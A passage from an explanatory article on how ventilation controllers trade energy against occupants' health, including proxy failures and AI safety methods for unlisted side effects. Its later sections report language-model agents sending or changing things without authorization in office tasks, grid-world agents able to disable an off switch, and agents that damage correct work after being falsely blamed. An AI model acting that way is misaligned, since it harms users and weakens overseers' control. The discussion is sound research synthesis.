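R is the number of people whom one infectious person infects per hour through the room's air, and N is the number of people who could catch the virus. As before, q is the rate at which the infectious person gives off quanta and p is the rate at which each person breathes. Q_clean is the room's equivalent clean airflow, which counts outdoor air, filtration, ultraviolet lamps, settling and decay. The controller estimates N from CO2 readings and supplies enough clean air to hold R at 0.05, or one infection for every 20 hours that an infectious person spends in the room. The controller therefore tries to save energy while treating risk as a constraint.

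The study used real measurements but compared the control strategies in simulation. Turning off the ventilation at night cut energy use by about half and barely changed the infection risk. Adding far-ultraviolet lamps to the risk-based controller gave the same average risk as MIT's pandemic ventilation for as little as a tenth of the energy cost. Johnson Controls, a building-controls company, helped fund the study and employed several of its authors.

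A fixed limit on R ignores how likely it is that someone infectious is in the room. In a classroom of 20 people who each have a 1 percent chance of being infectious, the model predicts 0.08 infections in an eight-hour day at the limit. If each infection leads to one day of sick leave at Polaroid's $320, the expected loss is about $26 a day, whereas ventilating one of the MIT classrooms cost at most about $2 in energy. If only one person in 5,000 is infectious, the expected loss falls to about 50 cents. The same limit can therefore be too loose during an outbreak and too strict when few people are infectious.

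Other designs respond to changing conditions. *Multi objective optimal control of multi zone VAV systems* describes a controller that minimizes energy use and transmission risk together and can switch between a normal and a pandemic mode. PANDEMIC, a 2023 controller by Jiang, Deng and colleagues, calculates airflow from the Wells–Riley equation. In *Ventilation and Temperature Control for Energy-efficient and Healthy Buildings* (Bian, Fu and colleagues, 2024), airflow depends on the number of occupants, the infection risk and whether people wear masks.

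An objective can also leave out energy instead of health. Haji Hosseinloo, Nabi and colleagues (2022), in *Data-driven control of COVID-19 in buildings*, trained a controller to steer air around a simulated restaurant so that customers inhaled as little virus as possible, with no energy term in the objective. The simulated ventilation system removed virus at a fixed rate, so the controller could not turn up the ventilation. If the controller could set the outdoor damper, the same objective would favour opening it fully even on the coldest day of the year.

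Bian and colleagues addressed another weakness, the assumption that a room's air is evenly mixed. Their controller models how air, heat and CO2 move through a two-dimensional slice of a meeting room. It minimizes energy use while keeping CO2 below 1,200 ppm at every point, by adding this term to the objective:

−0.1 × log(1,200 − highest CO2 in the room)

An additional ppm of CO2 raises this term 40 times as much at 1,190 ppm as at 800 ppm. The term also gives the controller a small incentive to lower CO2 that is already acceptable, which a penalty that starts at the limit does not.

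Over six simulated hours, the controller used 53 percent less energy than constant maximum airflow and 8 percent less than a controller that assumed the air was evenly mixed. The mixed-air controller let CO2 exceed the limit by up to 800 ppm in parts of the room, although the average it calculated mostly stayed within the limit. Some of those peaks may have been in places where nobody was breathing. The energy savings are uncertain because Bian and colleagues used a weighted sum of airflow and supply temperature as a stand-in for energy. This sum gives 158 kWh for one small room in six hours, which is far too high, so only the percentages are informative.

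### Learned controllers in 2025

The reward that Guo and colleagues gave their office controller shows how a designer can combine several health-related terms. During working hours, for each 15-minute step, it is

reward = −(E + 2.5 × T + 5 × H + C + P).

E is energy use in kWh, T is the number of degrees outside the comfort range, and H is the excess humidity. C is 1 if CO2 is at least 1,000 ppm and 0 otherwise. P is defined the same way for PM2.5, with a threshold of 10 micrograms per cubic metre. A 15-minute step at or above the CO2 threshold therefore counts as much as one kilowatt-hour of energy use, which is more than four times what the whole system used in an average step.

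Guo and colleagues tested three controllers in a simulation of the office with weather from Seoul.

| May to October | Fixed rules | MPC | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy (kWh) | 2,847 | 1,888 | 2,239 |
| Working hours within the comfort range | 82.5% | 69.6% | 95.2% |
| Working hours with PM2.5 above the threshold | 2.5% | 0.7% | under 0.1% |
| CO2 | below 1,000 ppm | occasionally above | below 1,000 ppm |

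The learned controller used 21 percent less energy than the fixed rules and kept the air at least as clean. Most of the saving came from running the chiller and fan at lower power, and the controller used the air purifier more than the rules did. Model predictive control (MPC) saved more energy, but partly by letting the room get too warm or humid, even though it had the same objective. Its model left out the heat from people and equipment, so it underestimated how much cooling the room would need.

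Savino, Razzano and colleagues (2025), in *Deploying deep reinforcement learning for low-level HVAC control in multi-zone buildings*, simulated four classrooms and a corridor at the Politecnico di Torino. They used the building's real shape and materials but invented a central air system, because the actual building has five separate rooftop units. The objective penalized energy use, uncomfortable temperatures, and the square of any CO2 excess over 1,000 ppm. One version of the controller received each room's temperature, while the other received only totals for the building.

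Savino and colleagues trained both versions on a schedule with people present all day, then tested them on shorter schedules without further training. The table shows energy use relative to the control sequences in ASHRAE's Guideline 36.

| Season and occupancy | Controller with each room's temperature | Controller with totals only |
|---|---|---|
| Winter, all day | −15.9% | −14.4% |
| Winter, mornings | −3.8% | +0.7% |
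| Winter, afternoons | +3.9% | −0.4% |
| Summer, all day | −17.4% | −17.3% |
| Summer, mornings | −16.3% | −10.4% |
| Summer, afternoons | −18.9% | +9.8% |

The headline saving of up to 17 percent applies to the schedule used to train the controllers, and the test periods included the training months. In winter, most of the saving came from replacing electric duct heaters with a heat pump, which does not necessarily affect the air people breathe.

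The improvement in CO2 is also less clear. With Guideline 36, winter levels occasionally rose above 1,600 ppm, probably because ventilation started too late in the morning. The learned controllers reduced these peaks, but their median CO2 was slightly higher. The penalty encourages this pattern because it weights large excesses heavily and does not reward reductions below 1,000 ppm. A higher median could offset some of the benefit of lower peaks.

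The only physical test in this group had no health term in its reward, which covered only energy and temperature. In *Designing reinforcement learning algorithms for building HVAC control*, Guo, Ham and colleagues (2025) ran a learned controller in the Berkeley test office for nine days and a rule-based one for 22. They used heat-emitting mannequins in place of people and injected CO2. On mild days the learned controller used 17 percent less energy and CO2 also fell, because it opened the damper for free cooling. It had almost no advantage on hot days, when the damper had to stay near its minimum. Anyone who tested such a controller only in mild weather might conclude that it needs no air-quality term.

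None of these studies measured illness, and some newer projects still leave air quality out of the objective. The controller that Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues published in May 2026 leaves CO2 to a separate rule, and the Smart Buildings Challenge does not score CO2.

### Where the weights come from

None of the three learned or optimizing controllers described in most detail here has an air-quality weight based on an estimate of the harm bad air does. Guo and colleagues searched for good weights on temperature and humidity but describe no similar search for CO2 and PM2.5, which both have a weight of 1. Bian and colleagues state theirs without explaining how they chose it.

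Savino and colleagues scaled the terms to similar sizes, then adjusted the weights by trial and error until the controllers used about 17 percent less energy than the baseline with acceptable temperatures and CO2. The saving therefore depends partly on when they stopped tuning. A different weight on CO2 might have given a smaller saving and cleaner air, and they could not determine from this procedure which result was better for the occupants.

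Another approach is to ask building managers how much each goal matters to them. *A preference driven multi criteria optimization tool for HVAC* chooses an air exchange rate using five criteria, including power use and the risks of catching influenza and tuberculosis. One of its scenarios prioritizes preventing infection during an influenza outbreak, and the other prioritizes saving energy when it is expensive. This approach makes the priorities explicit, but a building manager's preferences may not reflect how much illness harms the occupants.

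### The price of an extra litre per second

Published estimates can provide a price instead. Each additional L/s of outdoor air per worker costs between $0.40 and $1.30 a year in typical offices, based on the EPA's results, and $6.80 a year at Polaroid, based on Milton and colleagues' figure. Polaroid lost $320 per day of sick leave. All of these figures are in roughly 1990s prices.

To estimate the benefit, suppose an office worker takes five days of short-term sick leave a year, close to the rate on Polaroid's moderately ventilated floors. Those days cost $1,600, so each 1 percent reduction is worth $16. In the California classrooms, illness absence was 1.6 percent lower for each extra L/s per person, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.4 to 2.9 percent. Applying this result to office workers is a guess, but it gives the calculation a starting point.

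Suppose the estimate holds at 5 L/s, which is within the range of the classrooms, and that the health cost is proportional to 1/q as in the invented example. The benefit of another L/s then shrinks with the square of the rate. More air is worth buying until the benefit equals the energy cost, which happens at

best rate = 5 × √(yearly benefit of one more L/s at 5 L/s / yearly cost of one more L/s).

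| Fall in absence per extra L/s | Benefit at 5 L/s ($ per worker a year) | Best rate if an L/s costs $1.30 | Best rate if an L/s costs $6.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% (low end of the interval) | 6.40 | 11 L/s | 4.9 L/s |
| 1.2% (average weighted by precision) | 19.20 | 19 L/s | 8.4 L/s |
| 1.6% (combined estimate) | 25.60 | 22 L/s | 9.7 L/s |
| 2.9% (high end of the interval) | 46.40 | 30 L/s | 13 L/s |

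The best ventilation rate varies with the square root of the health estimate, so a sevenfold range in the estimate produces less than a threefold range in the rate. An office at 5 L/s should get more air in every case except the one with the smallest benefit and the highest cost, where the present rate is about right.

The rates of 20 L/s and above are not recommendations. They extend the classroom estimate far beyond most of the rates Mendell and colleagues measured, and many buildings would need larger equipment to heat or cool that much outdoor air.

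The confidence interval also understates the uncertainty because it leaves out the possible effects of season and district. In two of the three districts, the interval included a 2 percent increase in absence per L/s, in which case extra air would lose $32 a year before any energy cost. The biological case for an increase is weak, so a designer can reasonably give that possibility little weight, but the data from those districts alone do not rule it out.

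By this conversion, the invented health cost of 1.2/q corresponds to a 0.75 percent fall in absence per additional L/s at 5 L/s, which is within the published interval. The example is therefore not exaggerated by this measure.

### A wrong price and no price

Suppose the designer of the invented office's controller estimates the health cost at half its true value. The controller then minimizes 0.02q + 0.6/q and sets ventilation at about 5.5 L/s instead of 7.7. The true total cost is 33 cents per person per day, only 6 percent above the minimum of 31 cents. The next table shows the results of other errors, with a ventilation floor of 2.5 L/s unless noted.

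| Health cost in the objective | Outdoor air rate chosen (L/s per person) | True total cost ($ per person per day) | Above the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times the true value | 15.5 | 0.39 | 25% |
| Twice the true value | 11.0 | 0.33 | 6% |
| True value | 7.7 | 0.31 | 0% |
| Half the true value | 5.5 | 0.33 | 6% |
| A quarter of the true value | 3.9 | 0.39 | 25% |
| A tenth of the true value | 2.5 | 0.53 | 71% |
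| Omitted | 2.5 | 0.53 | 71% |
| Omitted, with a floor of 1 L/s | 1.0 | 1.22 | 294% |

Near the best ventilation rate, slightly reducing airflow saves almost as much in energy costs as it adds in health costs, so moderate errors in the price assigned to health harm raise the total cost only slightly. If the designer's price is k times the true one, the true total cost exceeds the minimum by a factor of (√k + 1/√k)/2, as long as the ventilation floor doesn't constrain the rate. Overestimating the price by a given factor raises the total cost as much as underestimating it by the same factor.

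This makes the California estimate more useful than its wide interval suggests. A designer who assumed that absence falls 1.2 percent per L/s would incur costs 15 percent above the minimum if the true figure were 0.4 percent, and 10 percent above it if the true figure were 2.9 percent. In the invented office, leaving health out would cost more than that in both cases, unless the ventilation floor was already close to the best rate. The floor still matters because a price on health that is ten times too low gives no more protection than leaving health out.

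The result depends on harm to health changing smoothly with the ventilation rate. If harm rose suddenly below some rate, setting the weight on health slightly too low could lead the controller to ventilate below that rate. The calculation also assumes that the health term in the objective falls only when harm falls.

### Lower CO2 with more virus in the air

That assumption fails if the designer penalizes CO2 in the objective and the controller can also operate a purifier. The controller keeps the purifier off to save electricity, as it does under a CO2 limit. If the penalty per ppm is high enough, it also opens the damper further. The table compares two settings in the six-person test office on the cold day, with outdoor CO2 at 420 ppm.

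| Setting | CO2 (ppm) | Power (W per person) | Equivalent clean air (L/s per person) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 L/s of outdoor air, purifier on | 1,000 | 223 | 44 |
| 14 L/s of outdoor air, purifier off | 790 | 336 | 18 |

The second setting has a lower CO2 reading than the first, but it uses 50 percent more power and has about 2.5 times the long-range infection risk. Raising the penalty on CO2 would not correct this, because the controller would bring in even more outdoor air and leave the purifier off.

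The MIT data include a similar case. Risbeck and colleagues calculated the infection risk in a classroom without mechanical ventilation, with a filter running and with it off. Switching the filter off roughly tripled the median transmission rate, while CO2 stayed the same.

A proxy can also improve when nobody is there to benefit. The CO2 penalty that Savino and colleagues used applies even when the building is empty, so their controller could get a better score by flushing out stale air in the evening, after the students have gone home. Weighting CO2 by the number of people present would remove that incentive.

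Replacing CO2 with a calculated infection risk solves the purifier problem, but the calculated risk is also a proxy. It depends on the filter efficiency someone entered, so a torn filter can count as a working one. It also assumes that clean air from any source prevents the same amount of illness. The air cleaners in the Los Angeles schools did not detectably change attendance, so the true benefit could be much smaller than the calculated one.

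An infection-risk term can also let other indoor pollutants build up. Ultraviolet lamps inactivate viruses but do not remove formaldehyde or the gases that people give off. Heating outdoor air used the most energy in the MIT rooms. If turning off the ventilation at night accounts for a factor of two in the tenfold energy saving, the daytime supply of outdoor air probably fell to around a fifth of its former level. Pollutants that only outdoor air removes could then reach about five times their former level indoors, while the calculated infection risk stayed the same. Requiring a minimum outdoor airflow as well would limit that increase but give up part of the saving.

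## Methods for side effects that nobody listed

Constraints and weighted terms protect only what a designer has named, so they will not cover radon if the designer never thought of it. AI safety researchers have proposed several methods for protecting variables that nobody named, mostly by discouraging an AI system from changing the world more than its task requires. Some of these methods would keep an outdoor-air damper open, but usually because someone had already chosen a good starting point or included health in the model.

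### A penalty for leaving the old schedule

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the general form of an impact penalty:

total reward = task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

The baseline is a reference state of the world, d measures how far the current state is from it, and β is a weight. The penalty should be large enough to stop a robot from breaking a vase to save a few steps, but small enough to let it break eggs to make an omelette.

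For a damper, the simplest baseline is the old ventilation schedule. In the invented office from earlier, an outdoor air rate of q costs 0.02q dollars per person per day in energy and 1.2/q dollars in ill health. Suppose the designer knows nothing about health and adds a penalty of β × (q − old rate)². The controller then settles 0.01/β L/s below the old rate, or at the floor of 1 L/s used in this table.

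| β | Rate chosen if the old rate was 10 L/s | True total cost ($) | Rate chosen if the old rate was 2.5 L/s | True total cost ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.0 | 1.22 | 1.0 | 1.22 |
| 0.002 | 5.0 | 0.34 | 1.0 | 1.22 |
| 0.004 | 7.5 | 0.31 | 1.0 | 1.22 |
| 0.01 | 9.0 | 0.31 | 1.5 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.32 | 2.4 | 0.55 |

With a starting rate of 10 L/s, every weight of 0.004 or more keeps the total cost within about 3 percent of the minimum, although the objective has no health term. The same penalty would also limit radon and anything else that outdoor air dilutes. But with a starting rate of 2.5 L/s, the old American minimum of 5 cfm, no weight brings the total cost below 0.53, because the penalty discourages changes to the starting schedule even when that schedule is bad.

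The penalty also blocks harmless savings that depart far from the building's usual operation. Examples include the night-time shutdown that Risbeck and colleagues simulated, if the usual schedule runs all night, and opening the damper wide for free cooling.

Other baselines create other problems, which Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated in grid worlds, small simulated environments where an agent moves between squares. In one, a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish to a hungry customer. With the starting state as the baseline, most versions of the penalty led the agent to take the dish off the belt, because the customer eating it would be irreversible. A building controller with this baseline might similarly work against occupants who open a window.

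Another baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. In a second grid world, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before the vase fell. With this baseline, the agent often then put the vase back and let it break, as would have happened without the agent. A controller rewarded for airing out a stuffy meeting room might likewise let the room become stuffy again after collecting the reward.

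Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step removed both problems in the tests. But someone still has to define "doing nothing". Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing means a crash. A robot driver would then get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Similarly, if a building's damper closes whenever its controller is off, the controller would get no penalty for keeping the damper closed.

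### A damper that can be reopened

Relative reachability, the distance measure that Krakovna and colleagues propose, counts how much harder the agent has made it to reach other states. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x, y) = γ^N,

where N is the number of steps the best route takes and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. The penalty is the average, over all states s, of

max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0).

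In the main test, the agent had to push a box out of its way. The shortest route left the box stuck in a corner, while a slightly longer one left it where the agent could still move it. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent could restore the baseline, gave both routes the maximum penalty, so the agent took the shorter one. With relative reachability, it took the longer route.

Suppose a damper has ten positions, each reachable from any other in one step, and γ is 0.99. Closing the damper lowers the reachability of its old position from 1 to 0.99 and makes no other position harder to reach, so the penalty is 0.001. Opening it has the same penalty. If γ is 1, both penalties are zero. The controller incurs the penalty only once, when it closes the damper, but saves energy for as long as the damper stays closed.

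Reopening the damper does not undo an infection. If the model's states recorded who had caught influenza, closing the damper would make some healthier states unreachable, and the penalty would reflect that. But the designer could build such a model only after thinking of influenza and estimating how the damper affects it.

Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaces reachable states with auxiliary goals:

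reward = task reward − λ × (sum over auxiliary goals of |Q(action) − Q(doing nothing)|) / scale

Q is the most reward the agent could still collect for an auxiliary goal after that step, λ is a weight, and the scale is usually the sum of the Q values for doing nothing. The penalty counts gains as well as losses, because an agent that disables its off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal.

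Turner and colleagues tested this in five grid worlds, including one with an off switch and one where the agent could bump into a person. The version that planned with a perfect model achieved the best outcome in all five. An ordinary agent did so in two, and an early form of relative reachability did so in three. A version that learned without a model failed the off-switch test. The auxiliary goals were random, and as few as five were enough, which supports the idea that a damaging action interferes with many goals at once.

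For the damper, suppose one auxiliary goal gives a point for every 15-minute step with CO2 below 1,000 ppm. With the discount factor that Turner and colleagues used (γ = 0.996), the controller can collect at most 250 points. After eight hours at 2.5 L/s of outdoor air per person, CO2 in the six-person test office would be about 2,100 ppm. Raising the supply to 28 L/s per person would bring it below 1,000 ppm in about 40 minutes, so the controller would have lost only three of the 250 points, although the occupants would have breathed stale air all day. The loss is small because the method protects the controller's ability to ventilate, which a closed damper hardly reduces.

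Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues argue in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others* that such penalties preserve the agent's own abilities, and that designers must explicitly consider effects on others. The objection fits building controllers well. An employee at home with influenza can do less of almost everything, but their absence makes the controller's task slightly easier because the office needs less air.

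### Treating the stated objective as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from the environments that the designer had in mind. The robot treats the stated objective as evidence about the true one and assigns each candidate a probability:

P(candidate) ∝ prior × exp(β × value of the training behaviour) / Z

The value is the score that a candidate objective gives to the behaviour the stated objective produces in training. β is the assumed competence of the designer, and Z adjusts for how high the candidate's scores are in general. Candidates that would have produced the same behaviour in training remain about equally likely. The robot then takes a sample of these candidates and chooses the plan whose lowest score across the sample is highest.

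In an experiment on inverse reward design, a designer wrote an objective for a robot using maps of dirt and grass, but the test maps also had lava on 5 percent of their squares. A robot that followed the objective literally often drove into the lava. A robot that used inverse reward design mostly avoided it, even with only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. The inverse reward design robot did much worse when the objective relied on a classifier that sorted each square into one of the familiar terrains.

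This method suits a damper surprisingly well. Suppose an engineer develops an energy objective in a building whose damper supplies a fixed 10 L/s per person, and someone later lets the controller move it. Nothing in training shows what outdoor air is worth. If the controller considers two candidates, that one L/s is worth nothing or 5 cents per person a day, and heating it costs 2 cents, then:

- closing the damper by 1 L/s gains 2 cents in the first case and loses 3 cents in the second;
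- opening it by 1 L/s loses 2 cents in the first case and gains 3 cents in the second.

Each change could make things worse, so the controller does not adjust the damper. That caution would be useful in the Smart Buildings Challenge, whose score omits air quality.

However, the result depends on the damper having been fixed during development. If the engineer had tuned the objective in a simulator with a movable damper and no air-quality readings, low ventilation would look like behaviour the engineer had approved. Krakovna and colleagues object more generally that the method assumes the stated objective was right for the training environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that a cautious robot also avoids good surprises, such as a pot of gold, and a cautious building controller could likewise refuse free cooling. The candidate objectives must also include one close to the true objective,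 so the method could not protect outdoor airflow if the controller's readings contained no trace of it.

### Feedback and a bounded loss

A controller could instead ask people. In *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020), the agent collects feedback about side effects, trains a model to predict them in new situations, and then plans again. The main task has priority, but the designer allows a certain "slack":

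minimize predicted side effects, subject to: best possible task reward − actual task reward ≤ slack

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) describes simulated tests in which a robot pushed a box across a floor with rugs it could dirty, and a car drove through puddles near pedestrians. Roughly 500 questions about randomly chosen actions greatly reduced the side effects. Having a person correct the agent as it worked took less feedback but required constant supervision. Demonstrations were less reliable because they gave no information about situations the demonstrator never entered. Where the agent could avoid the side effects completely, it typically needed no more than a 15 percent allowance for worse performance on its task. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) reports that a related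 approach combining different kinds of feedback also worked in four simulated settings.

By Eto and Meyer's estimate, a slack of 5 percent of operating energy costs would cover the whole increase in an office's ventilation from 5 to 20 cfm per person. An engineer may also find a slack easier to defend than a price on illness.

Timely feedback is hard to get for health harms. Saisubramanian and colleagues assume that people can observe the harm immediately after the action, as they can when a robot pushes a box across a rug and dirties it. Influenza appears days after infection. Occupants could report stuffiness at once, but they soon get used to body odour. The agent also needs to observe whatever determines the harm. When the researchers withheld the floor type from the robot, it could no longer learn properly where not to push the box.

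The 2022 paper also proposes changing the surroundings instead of the agent, for example by moving the rug. The equivalent in a building is a mechanical stop that keeps the damper from closing past a certain point. This works with any controller and needs no learning, but the person who fits the stop has to know that people need the air.

### The two remedies in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show how optimizing an incomplete objective can do unlimited harm, and prove that two changes to their model prevent it.

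Under the first, the robot must keep every unmentioned attribute at its starting value. If the objective matches how people value the mentioned attributes when the others are fixed, any gain in the objective is an equal gain for people. In the office, the controller could run the chiller more efficiently or switch off the ventilation at night, but it could not save energy by harming anyone's health. It could replace some outdoor air with filtration if health stayed the same.

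This approach depends on the robot being able to hold constant many attributes that nobody has listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge is hard. No sensor in the building measures health, so an engineer would have to fix the outdoor air rate instead, which amounts to an infinite penalty for leaving the old schedule.

Under the second remedy, people revise the objective at regular intervals or switch the robot off. This alone guarantees nothing, because a robot might sacrifice a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before anyone could react. The guarantee needs further conditions:

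- The robot must be efficient, which means that it reduces an omitted attribute only as far as its gains require.
- The objective must contain the attributes that currently give people the most utility for the budget they use.
- The robot must change the world slowly enough that this ranking still holds at the next revision.

A building can fail even the first condition. If a fault locks out the economizer in mild weather, the building uses more cooling energy and gets less outdoor air, which benefits nobody.

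The invented office shows how the other two work. At 10 L/s per person, a slight cut in the ventilation rate saves 2 cents per L/s and adds only 1.2 cents in ill health, so people can safely start with an energy-only objective. At 7.7 L/s, the saving equals the added health cost, and people must stop the controller or change its objective. A controller that lowers the rate by 0.5 L/s a week reaches 7.7 L/s in about five weeks and 2.5 L/s after 15.

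In the model, combining the remedies leads to the best possible state. At each revision, the objective contains the attributes that provide the most and least utility relative to the budget they use, and the robot holds the rest constant. If an office has only two attributes, money and health, that objective contains both, so someone must still write the complete objective.

### Revising the objective with sick-leave data

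People would need to learn about the effect on health within weeks. But if the combined California estimate is right, a district with 1,000 classrooms would need about 16 months of school to detect how a ventilation change of 1 L/s per person affects absence. Allowing for clustering of illness raises that to roughly 12 years. To meet the condition with these data alone, the controller would have to change the ventilation rate very slowly, over many months or years.

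A newer method tolerates delay and noise better. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt attainable utility preservation by replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from a panel of overseers, which can be smaller AI models. The agent chooses the action with the highest

utility − λ × (sum over overseers of |score of the action − score of a safe baseline action|),

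and after each step the weight changes:

λ_new = λ_old + η × (observed harm − target harm).

The agent thus becomes more cautious after doing harm and less cautious otherwise. If each report of harm arrives at most D steps late, average harm after t steps is at most

target + (K + D) / (t + 1),

where K depends on how far the weight may have to rise and how quickly it can. For a controller that acts every 15 minutes, a ten-day delay is 960 steps. The delay's contribution would fall below one percentage point after about 1,000 days.

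The other conditions are harder to meet. The baseline action must do no harm, and errors in the reports must average out to zero. But people fall ill under the old schedule too, often with infections they caught elsewhere. If the controller counted every sick day as harm and the target was lower than the ordinary rate of illness, λ would keep rising until the controller took only the baseline action. Counting only the illness caused by the damper would avoid this, but that illness cannot be identified from the building's records alone.

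People could revise the objective using same-day measurements of outdoor airflow and published estimates of its effect on health. This is fast enough, but it protects only against harms that researchers have already studied.

Luo and colleagues used an informal version of this remedy when they revised BCOOLER's constraints with facility managers during the trials, but the managers' readings would not have shown an extra case of influenza.

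### Tests on current AI agents

Agents built on language models now handle email, calendars and code, where unlisted side effects are common. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks each, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, though newer models have since replaced several of the 11. In 15.2 percent of runs, the model changed or sent something without the user's authorization, such as commenting on an internal ticket when asked only to reply to a customer. The rate ranged from 5.5 to 25.9 percent across models, although they completed similar shares of their tasks.

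Among successful runs, 12.8 percent had such side effects. This includes runs with ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked a question and the benchmark counts the goal as met whatever the model does. For clear requests, the rate is 4.1 percent.

The benchmark counts any change outside a list of permitted ones as a side effect, so nobody has to list every possible harm. But this would not protect a building's occupants, because the harm comes from moving the damper, which an energy controller is permitted to do.

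Overman and Bayati tested their penalty on a language model playing a text adventure in which players can gain points by lying, stealing or hurting others. The table shows averages over ten runs of 100 steps each.

| Setting | Steps with avoidable violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
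| Always the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |

At the loosest target, violations fell by about 40 percent with no loss of reward, while stricter targets reduced reward substantially. A second test, on software tasks, also kept unwanted outcomes near the target but reduced the number of tasks solved. These results are encouraging for controlling known harms. But the experiment provides little evidence about harms that nobody named, because each overseer had an assigned concern, such as honesty or fairness, and the feedback relied on the game's list of violations.

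Asking people, the remedy that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues hoped for, also has problems in practice. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) compares ways of training small agents on examples of mistakes. None of the trained agents learned to ask which contact the user meant when the request was ambiguous. People's corrections can also be wrong. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tests agents on 365 tasks in which a user falsely blames correct work for a later problem. The agents often damage the work in response, though less often when saved evidence supports the original work. Building staff could face the same problem if occupants blamed the ventilation for an influenza wave that began elsewhere, and airflow records would help them check.

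The experiments described here on impact penalties, inverse reward design and learning from feedback used grid worlds, other simple simulations, text games and software tasks, and none took place in a building.

### Choosing the baseline and the auxiliary goals

Critics object that these methods bring back the specification problem, because someone has to choose the baseline and the auxiliary goals. Saisubramanian and colleagues cite Lindner and others, who found that an agent's behaviour is sensitive to the choice of baseline and distance measure. The damper examples support this, since the same penalty gives a good result with a baseline of 10 L/s and a poor one with a baseline of 2.5 L/s.

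Auxiliary goals can work without being good ones, but random goals can refer only to what the model represents. Turner and colleagues' random goals worked, and *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) generates the extra goal automatically by rewarding the agent for staying able to complete possible future tasks. If a building model contains temperatures and damper positions but no people, no random goal would be about influenza.

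To address the worry about baselines, Overman and Bayati tested four of them, and the rate of harm stayed within 1.1 percentage points of the target with each. This shows that feedback can compensate for the choice of baseline when people have defined the harm and can observe it. Without such feedback, the controller could not correct a poor baseline.

Choosing a baseline is much easier than listing every harm. An engineer who forbids a controller to go below last winter's measured airflow without approval doesn't need to know about influenza, formaldehyde or radon. This rule would have prevented most of the possible harms in the office that starts at 10 L/s, but it would have preserved them in the office that starts at 2.5 L/s. Only someone who compared the old rate with the health evidence would have known that the 2.5 L/s baseline was too low.
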